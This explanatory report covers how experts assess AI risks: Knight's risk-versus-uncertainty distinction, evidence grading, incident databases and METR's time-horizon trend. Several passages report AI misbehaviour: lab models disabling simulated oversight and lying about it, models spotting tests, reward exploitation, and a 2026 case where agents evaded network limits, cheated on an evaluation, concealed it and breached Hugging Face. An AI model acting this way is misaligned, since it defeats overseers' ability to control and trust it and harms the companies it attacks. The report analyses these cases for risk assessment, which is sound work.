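# Known and unknown risks from advanced AI: how experts separate foreseeable harms from deep uncertainty

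## What is meant by risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Risk assessment for advanced AI means working out what harms AI systems could cause, how likely and how serious each harm is, and how confident to be in those judgments. Engineers have long done similar work for nuclear plants and spacecraft, and insurers for fires and shipwrecks. AI is harder to assess because only some of its harms have been recorded and can be counted, others have never happened, and the systems change from year to year. Experts therefore try to distinguish between harms whose probability they can estimate, harms they can only describe, and harms nobody has thought of yet. Most of the vocabulary for these distinctions comes from economics and policy analysis and predates AI technology.

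This report is mostly about general-purpose AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, defines this as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The definition includes a chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions, but not a program that only plays chess. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal with little human supervision by planning a series of steps, using tools such as a web browser, and keeping a memory of what it has done. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that autonomy and memory introduce their own failures. For instance, an attacker can plant false entries in an agent's memory to steer what it does later.

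### Knight's distinction

In everyday speech, "risk" covers anything bad that might happen. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight used the word more narrowly, for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past records. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is nearly unique.

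His everyday example of risk is champagne bottles bursting in the cellar. No producer can tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share of them does, so producers can treat the loss as a fixed cost and include it in the price, along with labour and materials. If 2 bottles in 100 burst, each independently of the rest, a cellar of 50,000 loses about 1,000, and in most years the count will be within about 60 of that. Fire insurance works on the same principle, with the insurer pooling buildings that belong to many owners.

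In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight illustrates uncertainty with a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer can estimate the cost of the building and form a view of demand, but he cannot calculate the probability that his view is wrong, because there are too few similar decisions to calculate it from. He could count factory extensions in general and see what proportion were profitable, though Knight finds it hard to imagine anyone acting on such a count. But Knight concedes that nothing is absolutely unique and that one can always form a class by defining similarity loosely enough, which makes the distinction between risk and uncertainty one of degree.

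AI risks fall at both ends of that scale. Scams that use AI-generated content recur, so an assessor could in principle count them, although Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on their prevalence are still limited. A permanent loss of human control over a highly capable system has no precedent. An assessor must choose which events to treat as similar, such as industrial accidents, earlier technologies or coups, and different choices give different estimates.

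### Ignorance and deep uncertainty

The manufacturer knows that the extension will either pay or not. Under ignorance, the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. When chlorofluorocarbons came into use as refrigerants around 1930, engineers valued them because they did not burn or poison people, and nobody considered damage to the ozone layer until the 1970s. Knight touched on this briefly when he mentioned occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

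An incomplete list also distorts the probabilities of the outcomes it includes. Suppose an assessor divides 100% among five outcomes in the right proportions, but outcomes missing from the list should have 20%. The five should then total 80%, and an outcome rated at 50% should be at 40%. Nobody can make this correction in advance, because the size of the missing share is unknown. The best available response is to search for missing outcomes and leave a margin for those the search does not find.

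Policy analysts use a broader term, deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, apply it where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following:

- the model that describes how the main driving forces relate to one another (does cheaper AI labour raise the demand for human work or replace it?);
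- the probability distributions for the variables and parameters in that model;
- the value of the possible outcomes.

The AI question in the list is an illustration, as the three authors worked on sustainable development. Knight's uncertainty corresponds roughly to the item on probabilities. The definition also counts disagreement, not only lack of knowledge, so a decision can be deeply uncertain even when everyone involved feels sure. Other writers call roughly the same condition "radical", "fundamental" or "severe" uncertainty. *Introduction* (Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi, 2022), which opens a journal issue on the subject, widens the definition further to include doubt about which theory of rational choice to apply. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025), a student paper, uses the idea to criticize the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into tiers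 by risk. Fry argues that "risk" is the wrong word for some of these technologies because nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome.

Andy Stirling, a science-policy researcher at the University of Sussex, drew the lines differently. His scheme rates knowledge of the probabilities and knowledge of the outcomes separately. Where both are firm, there is risk. Where people can list the outcomes but have no good grounds for probabilities, there is uncertainty in Knight's sense. Where both are weak, there is ignorance. The remaining combination is ambiguity: people are fairly sure what will happen, or it has happened already, and they disagree about what it amounts to. Students hand in essays that chatbots wrote. Nobody needs a forecast of that, yet teachers can disagree on whether the result is lost learning or a change in what is worth learning, and a better probability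 estimate would not settle the matter. (Some economists use "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities, which is nearly the reverse.)

### The matrix of knowns and unknowns

Recent AI papers often use another grid. Three of its labels come from a 2002 remark by Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense: known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Later writers added the fourth, unknown knowns. In Wisakanto and colleagues' version, one axis is awareness (whether assessors have noticed the hazard) and the other is understanding (whether the knowledge to explain it exists). *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same axes. The table combines examples and methods from the two papers.

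| | Aware? | Understood? | AI example | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | A system exploits a flaw in its reward function, in a way that testers can reproduce | Measurement |
| Known unknowns | Yes | No | A sudden jump in ability that past trends lead researchers to expect, in a form they cannot specify | Scenarios, threat models |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | A model does worse on data unlike its training data; machine-learning researchers have documented this, but safety testers seldom check for it | Review of assumptions, monitoring after release |
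| Unknown unknowns | No | No | A new kind of failure from a combination of factors that nobody anticipated | Open-ended exploration, spare safety margin |

The example in the bottom row has to be vague, because a hazard no longer belongs in that row once someone describes it. Only past cases can serve as specific examples. Yu and colleagues cite one from LLMArena, a test environment in which several AI agents interact. Researchers there observed group behaviour, such as herding, that they had not set out to find. Unknown knowns take much less work to deal with, because somebody already has the knowledge, often in a neighbouring field, and the assessor only has to read it.

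Yu and colleagues sorted 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into these cells. They placed 170 under known knowns, 33 under known unknowns, 5 under unknown knowns and 2 under unknown unknowns. Part of this imbalance arises because the designer of a fixed test must know what to test for. The sorting also depends on the researchers' judgement, and they stopped adding benchmarks once new ones showed no new patterns, so the counts don't cover every benchmark. Even so, anyone who takes a good safety score to mean that a system is safe in general is relying on tests that mostly cover known hazards.

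The term "known unknown" can mislead because its meaning varies between papers. Andreoletti and colleagues use it for something whose probability people can measure, which is Knight's risk. In the AI papers, it means a hazard that people expect but do not understand, which is much closer to Knight's uncertainty.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

A further distinction applies to all of these, between aleatory uncertainty, which is due to chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which is due to what the assessor does not know. Knight's urn of coloured balls illustrates both. One man knows that the urn holds three red balls for every black one, while another knows only that it holds both colours. Both face aleatory uncertainty because chance determines which ball comes out next. The second man also faces epistemic uncertainty because he does not know the proportions.

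More data can reduce only the epistemic part of the uncertainty. If the second man draws 100 balls, replacing each one, and gets 75 reds, he can estimate the share of reds at 75%, give or take about 8 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. After 10,000 draws in the same ratio, the margin falls below one point, but the next ball is just as unpredictable. Language models behave similarly when they select their words partly at random. By repeating a prompt many times, testers can estimate precisely how often the model gives a dangerous answer, but they can't predict which user will receive it.

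The draws are informative only while the urn stays the same, but developers keep updating their models and users keep finding new things to ask of them. Some gaps in knowledge may also be impossible to close. In *Uncertainty*, Dow (2016) contrasts missing information, whose extent people can quantify, with the uncertainty that the economist John Maynard Keynes described, which nobody can eliminate even in principle. What an assessor treats as chance also depends on how closely anyone can measure the process. Knight observed that someone who could measure every circumstance of the draw would, it seems, be able to predict the ball.

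### Whether every event has a probability

Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, reject Knight's distinction. On their view a rational person can always assign a probability, and they usually argue this using bets. If a ticket pays 100 dollars when a given event happens, there is some price at which a person would be equally content to buy or sell it. If that price is 20 dollars, the person is acting as though the event had a probability of 20%, whether or not they have any statistics. Bayesians argue that people who must decide cannot avoid taking such positions, so it is better to state the number than to act on a hidden one. *Risk and uncertainty*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is partly for readers who do not yet see the distinction as "obviously flawed". Knight himself encountered an early form of the objection from the economist Irving Fisher, who held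 that probability is always an estimate.

Knight conceded that business people put numbers on their own judgement, and that someone facing a single case acts on such a number just as they would on any other probability. But he argued that such an estimate, though expressed as a proper fraction like a probability, lacks the grounds of one.

The urn example shows that two equal probabilities can differ greatly in firmness because they rest on different grounds. Suppose two people both put the chance of drawing a red ball at 50%. One has counted 50 red balls and 50 black, while the other knows only that both colours are present and treats every mixture as equally likely. If ten draws with replacement all come up red, the person who counted stays at 50%, but the other should now say 11/12, or about 92%.

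A Bayesian can accept all of this, because probability theory lets the second person assign probabilities to the possible mixtures and update them. The dispute is then about where the initial probabilities come from. Equal weights are at least a natural starting point for an urn, but there is no agreed list of possibilities to weight when the question is whether humans will lose control of an AI system within twenty years. Two competent people can start with such different probabilities that the evidence available before a decision will not bring them to agreement.

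There is some evidence that precise-looking estimates can be badly misleading. *Keep it complex* (2015), a blog post on a comment that Stirling published in *Nature*, describes his review of 63 peer-reviewed studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. The individual studies gave narrow ranges of uncertainty, but together they offered policymakers no clear consensus. This suggests that either many of the ranges were too narrow or the studies were measuring different things under one name. The STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* adds that when different assumptions lead to very different answers, interested parties have a reason to choose the assumptions that produce the number they want.

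Experts can still give probabilities despite these limits, but there is reason to ask which past cases and which model each estimate is based on, and how much it would change if a reasonable critic chose others. For cases where the answers are poor, analysts have developed decision methods that don't require probabilities.

### Capability and impact

A capability is something an AI system can do under test, while its impact is what follows from its use in the world. Impact also depends on who uses the system, how often, for what purpose, and what obstacles they face, so a forecaster could predict next year's test scores perfectly and still be wrong about the harm. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, even though the leading models are equally capable everywhere.

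Yu and colleagues give the example of Claude 3 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024. It refused 81% of a benchmark's requests for sexual content and 85% of its requests for violent or extremist content, so the two problems look about equal on the test. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, about 5.9% of queries were sexual and 0.8% were violent or extremist. Multiplying the share of requests not refused by how common such requests are gives roughly 115 failures per 10,000 queries for sexual content and 12 for violence and extremism. The calculation assumes that real requests succeed as often as test prompts do, and Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is a biased sample. A count of failures also does not measure how much damage each one does, and a single answer that helps a violent attack may do more harm than a great many answers with sexual content.

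Foreseeable harms can be severe and uncertain ones can be likely, although the terms are often misread as "mild" and "unlikely". AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery are well documented and easy to predict, and they do serious damage to victims. When a harm is uncertain, the lack of good grounds for a probability is no evidence that the probability is low. Andreoletti and colleagues quote a 1937 passage in which Keynes wrote "We simply do not know" about matters for which there was no scientific basis to calculate any probability. His first example was the prospect of a European war, which began two years later.

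## Sorting claims of harm by the evidence behind them

Before estimating how likely a harm is, an assessor needs to know what kind of evidence there is for it. Most claims about harm from AI rest on one of four kinds:

- Documented in the world: victims, courts, companies or journalists have recorded actual cases.
- Shown in controlled tests: researchers have produced the behaviour in an experiment, but nobody has recorded it causing harm elsewhere.
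- Projected from a trend: the harm would follow if something people have measured, such as the length of the tasks AI agents can complete, keeps changing as it has so far.
- Argued from theory: there are reasons to expect the harm, but no case or measurement shows it directly.

The list runs roughly from the strongest support to the weakest, though a careful experiment can be stronger evidence than a single news story. A grade reflects only the strength of the evidence, so a harm near the bottom may still be the most serious.

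A single topic usually contains several claims with different grades. There are documented cases of criminals using cloned voices to trick people into sending money. The claim that AI has increased the total amount of fraud has much weaker support, because it requires an estimate of how much fraud there would have been without AI. An assessor who grades "AI fraud" as one item may treat the increase as established because individual cases are documented.

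### Observed and anticipated risks

An early, simpler version of this grading had only two labels. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) listed 21 risks from language models, the systems behind chatbots. It marked a risk as "observed" if it had already appeared, and as "anticipated" if researchers still had to show that it occurred in the real world. Many of the same researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, published a shorter account in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022).

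*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines many such lists, reproduces the labels. It classes hate speech and harm from false information in fields such as medicine or law as observed, and illegitimate surveillance and damage to creative economies as anticipated.

The labels show which risks had direct support, but they are coarse. A risk counts as "observed" after a single case, so the label doesn't separate harms that happen once a year from those that happen a million times a day. "Anticipated" covers both behaviour that researchers can already produce in a laboratory and behaviour they expect only by analogy with older technology.

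Weidinger and colleagues worked on their list of risks from autumn 2020 to summer 2021 and called it a snapshot. They left out risks that depended on abilities they thought were several years away, and risks from models that combine language with images or robotics. The absence of fake video from the list therefore doesn't mean they thought it harmless.

### Five risks in the International AI Safety Report

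Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence for AI risks as uneven. They say empirical evidence is now robust on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity, while the case for some other risks rests on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. They do not formally grade each risk. The grades in the table come from using the four kinds of evidence to classify their findings, which cover work published before December 2025.

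| Risk | Grade | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Documented | Recorded cases, including executives who sent millions to impostors | No reliable statistics on how often it happens or how much people lose |
| Cyberattack | Documented where AI assists human attackers; controlled tests for attacks without them | A developer's report that one attacker automated 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion | Separating the effect of AI from other causes, such as better detection of attacks |
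| Biological misuse | Controlled tests | A model that outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures | Whether a novice could turn such advice into a weapon |
| Loss of control | Theory, with controlled tests of some of the parts | Models that disabled simulated oversight in a laboratory | Whether such behaviour would grow into a severe loss of control in more capable systems |
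| Labour effects | Documented for some groups of workers; projected for the whole economy | Falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations | Little data on which occupations actually use AI |

Bengio and colleagues judge AI's contribution to recent trends separately for each type of cyberattack. They call a contribution "very likely" for phishing and deepfakes and "likely" for influence operations. For the theft of data and credentials, they think AI's part was limited and probably secondary to other factors. They use "very likely" when a task is clearly within AI's abilities and several sources report that multiple attackers use AI for it. This evidence reasonably supports the claim that AI played some part, but it doesn't show how large that part was, because nobody can observe the same two years without AI.

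Evidence on biological misuse comes almost entirely from tests, and researchers cannot run all the tests they would like. A realistic experiment on weapons development could break national law or an international treaty, and publishing the results could help an attacker. Researchers therefore often use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. In one recent study that used such a substitute, AI systems without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help compared with internet access alone. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, and results from a larger study, funded by an industry group, were not yet available. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices, which is a weaker claim than a finding that the models do help.

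Researchers have tested only parts of the loss-of-control scenarios that worry Bengio and colleagues, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. To cause such a scenario, a system would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a setting that gave it the opportunity. Laboratory studies have examined some of the capabilities and tendencies separately. In one experiment, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. This shows that models can behave this way under a strongly worded instruction, but not how often they would under an ordinary one. Nobody has observed the full scenario, and experts disagree about whether it is plausible.

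Labour effects differ from the other four because good statistics on employment existed long before AI. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, although several other studies found declines among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. It is hard to project from these early results to systems that can do far more.

### Confidence and likelihood

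The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a more formal system in which authors judge confidence and likelihood separately. Confidence is how well supported a finding is. Authors rate it from "very low" to "very high", based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts and studies agree. They express likelihood, the probability of an outcome, in words with fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Authors generally use these words only where the evidence is good enough to support a probability.

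The IPCC's 2021 projections of sea-level rise show why it helps to separate likely outcomes from deeply uncertain ones. For a future with very high emissions, the IPCC gave a likely range of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100. It could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because of deep uncertainty about how ice sheets behave, but it had low confidence in that figure and gave it no probability. Someone planning a sea wall therefore knows that the higher figure is possible and that nobody has good grounds for saying how probable it is.

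AI assessments could use the same method. An assessor might write that AI has very likely contributed to the rise in phishing, with medium confidence, because the sources agree but many of them are security companies and AI developers reporting their own observations. For a severe loss of control, the assessor might report low confidence and low agreement among experts, and give no estimate of likelihood. Readers would then be less likely to assume that the probability is small. The method would also distinguish between the two estimates of 50% in Knight's urn example.

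A confidence level on each finding would also show where experts disagree. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, published a preliminary report in July. According to its disclaimer, the content reflects a broad consensus, and no member is expected to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell from the disclaimer which findings all 40 members support.

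The IPCC's method has drawbacks. Experts must review the research behind every finding, and in AI that research can go out of date within months. Some readers will also confuse low confidence with low probability, even though the method is designed to separate them.

### What incident databases can show

Much of the evidence for documented harms comes from incident databases, which collect reports of cases where AI caused or nearly caused damage. One well-checked case is enough to show that a harm exists. Bengio and colleagues use one of these databases, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), to show that monthly reports of incidents with AI-generated content have risen significantly since 2021. But this rise does not establish how common the harm is, or even that it has become more common.

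The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms that people report

A database of incidents gives only the number of reported cases. Suppose it records 100 frauds with cloned voices in one year and 200 in the next. If victims reported 5% of cases in the first year and 10% in the second, perhaps because of news coverage, there were 2,000 cases in both years. If people also made 10 million voice clones in the first year and 20 million in the second, the rate fell from 200 frauds per million clones to 100, even though reports doubled. But if the share of victims who reported had instead fallen from 5% to 1%, the same 200 reports would mean 20,000 cases, ten times as many as the year before. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones. Victims of fraud often stay silent out of embarrassment or fear of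 further harm, and so do institutions.

Entries can also overlap. In July 2026, AI agents from the developer OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people to use. The OECD monitor has at least five entries from 2026 that cover or mention this breach:

- 20 July: *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*
- 25 July: *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*
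- 28 July: *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*
- 31 July: *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*
- 6 September: *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki and Attack on Hugging Face*

Some of these entries also cover other events, such as the takeover of a German website, so they are not simple duplicates. But anyone who treated each entry as a separate event would count the Hugging Face breach five times. The first three summaries describe a single agent, while the September one describes thousands. The summaries are labeled "AI generated", and the explanations beside several of them refer to the news article behind the entry, so a count of such entries partly reflects the amount of news coverage.

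Surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers know how many people they asked, so they can calculate a rate, which they can't do from a collection of news stories. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, which Bengio and colleagues cite, 2.2% (roughly 350 people) said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. This figure is still imperfect because some victims never find out that such images exist and others may not want to tell an interviewer.

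### The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach

In September 2026 the UN panel published a brief on the breach, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around limits on their network access, cheated on an evaluation and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, and no human directed the individual steps. The direct damage seems to have been limited. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, reports that Hugging Face found the agents had reached five customer datasets but saw no sign of changes to its public models.

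The panel treats the breach as a case of misalignment, meaning that a system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what its users intend. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's distinction between misalignment and ordinary error. Errors caused by a lack of knowledge usually decrease as a system becomes more competent, but misalignment may get worse because better planning helps the system pursue the wrong goal. According to the panel, the OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on an evaluation and conceal the evidence, which their developers had not assigned them to do.

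In the brief's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions under which people could lose control of an AI system: its goal conflicts with theirs, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. He said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These conditions resemble the three factors in the International AI Safety Report, which he also chaired. Early in the year, most of the evidence on AI systems evading oversight came from experiments. An assessor can now grade that behaviour as documented, because agents evaded oversight while breaking into a real company's systems.

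The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe and lasting loss of control. It separates what happened in 2026 from what more capable agents might do later, and warns that stopping the 2026 agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

The successful response is only weak evidence against an eventual loss of control, as a short calculation shows. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of that loss at 10%. People would probably have stopped agents of this ability either way, say with a probability of 95% if a loss of control is coming and 99% if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then lowers the assessor's estimate only to about 9.6%. These numbers are illustrative, but any two probabilities that close together would change the estimate very little.

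The panel applies the same reasoning to uncertainty. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the lack of a prediction as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. If nobody can estimate the probability, it is because the available methods and data are inadequate, which would be equally true whether or not the world was heading for disaster.

The grade also depends on definitions, so two assessors who agree on the facts of the case could still disagree about whether a loss of control has ever happened. Under the definition in the panel's press release, people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they have no dependable way to steer, limit or halt it. According to the OECD monitor's summary, OpenAI did not detect the attack for days, so someone could argue that the breach briefly met this definition. The breach did not meet the stricter definition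 in the International AI Safety Report, because the companies regained control without extreme cost.

How much the breach reveals about future systems depends on why it happened. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws an ordinary immediate lesson, that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its graver concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. Better isolation and monitoring should prevent a repeat if poor security was the main cause, but stronger agents might find ways around the new barriers if the main cause was training. The evidence so far does not show how much each contributed. The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen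 Is Happening*, written before METR's review was complete, noted that METR would address a specific set of questions and had made clear that it was not searching comprehensively for root causes. The press release also states that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". That is a broad conclusion to draw from one developer's failure, although the panel points out that other researchers have also observed misaligned goals.

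Some panel members objected to how other people described the danger. At an event on 21 September, the news agency AFP asked about Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI developer Anthropic, who had said that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Joelle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, replied that investing in fear was "not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't. Maria Ressa, the panel's other co-chair, criticized debate that treats AI risk as either existential or unimportant. AFP's report, published in New Vision as *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), also quotes Bengio, who distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" and said that experts still disagree about the latter.

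Barral works for a company that develops AI and has an interest in how the public sees it, but her point doesn't depend on that. Coxon's statement is about what developers believe, so even if it is accurate, it is evidence of expert opinion, and an assessor should not give it the same grade as a record of something AI agents did. However, objecting to alarming language doesn't make the outcome less likely.

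### Common errors in grading

People often wrongly treat a laboratory result as the rate of harm in the real world. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Scam calls that use cloned voices may succeed less often, because the person may not answer, may become suspicious of the request or may call a relative to check, and the bank may stop the payment. Results from one test may not even apply to another. An AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level cybersecurity competition solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

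Laboratory tests can understate a harm as well as overstate it. Tools for detecting deepfakes perform about 50% worse on deepfakes in circulation than on researchers' usual test sets, so the laboratory results understate the problem. Some models can now distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous behaviour could appear less often in tests than in use.

A failure to find a harm is evidence of safety only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose a study gives an AI system to 20 novices and only the internet to another 20, and the AI doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%. On average, four people would succeed with the AI and two without it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The researchers would report no significant effect even though the real effect was large. Bengio and colleagues note that early studies of biological misuse had small samples and possibly unrepresentative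 participants, so their weak results offer limited reassurance. The national employment studies are more informative, because a large fall in total employment would have been hard to miss.

Finally, a grade can stay in use after newer evidence has made it out of date. *The AI risk repository* dates from 2024, but the labels it reproduces from Weidinger and colleagues reflect what researchers had observed by 2021. It lists damage to creative economies as anticipated, although writing jobs on one online platform had already fallen by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

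The February 2026 International AI Safety Report became outdated even faster. Bengio and colleagues wrote then that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish in the real world. Recorded Future describes the July breach as the first known case in which a model apparently did so independently. Recorded Future sells security services and may gain from dramatic descriptions, but the UN panel's finding that no human directed the individual steps supports its account.

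An assessor can guard against this by dating every grade and writing down in advance what would change it. For cyberattacks, one well-documented case without human direction would move the claim from "controlled tests" to "documented", and the July breach appears to be such a case. The breach is not a reason to change the grades for biological misuse or labour effects, and one breach at one developer is not enough to estimate how often such attacks will happen.

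## Extending trends in what AI systems can do

Predicting which harms could become possible in two years requires estimating what AI systems will be able to do by then. Forecasters usually extrapolate, which means they measure an ability in a series of past systems, find a regular pattern and assume it will continue. Every grade of "projected from a trend" depends on this assumption. Because developers keep changing AI systems, forecasters also have to judge whether the causes of past growth will last.

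Most AI tests don't stay useful long enough to show a long trend. Models soon get nearly every question right, and researchers then write a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. The 2025 Second Thoughts newsletter article *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR got around this by placing every task on a single scale, the time a skilled person needs to do it.

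### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR sets out its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that it updates as it tests new models:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
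2. An AI model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.
5. After repeating this for many models, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates.

The curve in the third step has the form

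p = 1 / (1 + (T/H)^b)

where p is the chance of success, T is the human time for the task, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean that the model works for two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, as a freelancer would be. An employee who knew the code might need much less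 time.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the group of people it timed doing them was too small and unrepresentative. METR accepts much of the first criticism. It acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained, that a computer can score them, and that models do worse on messier work.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. If every estimate were twice the true time, every horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The available data could not rule out that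 METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and the measured trend slower than the true one.

### Two years ahead from one starting point

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, its future value is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/D)

where H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and D is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line, because each period of length D adds one doubling.

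In January 2026 METR (2026) published a table that gives Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. The table also has three doubling times, which differ in how far back the fit goes. Here is what each of them implies for November 2027, 730 days after the start:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Projected horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
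| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.7 | about 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 5.6 | about 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 8.2 | about 1,600 hours |

In 40-hour weeks, the three projections come to less than two weeks of work, a little over six weeks, and most of a working year. The longest is 23 times the shortest, although all three have the same starting point and use the same formula.

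The statistical error is smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of fitting window. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which would spread the middle projection from about 136 to 582 hours. Its interval for the middle doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives about 124 to 600 hours. If the two errors are treated as independent, combining them gives a range whose top is roughly nine times its bottom. That range still excludes the uncertainty from the fitting window.

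The estimated doubling time also depends on which tasks are included. When METR revised its task suite for the January table, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The January values are now out of date because METR corrected a separate mistake in its fitting in March, but the arithmetic works the same way with other values.

A forecaster therefore needs a reason for choosing a particular window. One reason to start in 2024 is that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared late that year. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers. If this method caused the faster growth and still has room to improve, the recent trend is the better guide. But developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning quickly only while it was a small part of their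 budgets. Once it takes a large share, that spending can grow no faster than the total budget, which is a reason to expect slower doubling.

The faster growth since 2024 may also be partly due to the scale, which measures tasks by how long they take humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly any harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, so any fit that starts in 2024 includes some of these easy gains.

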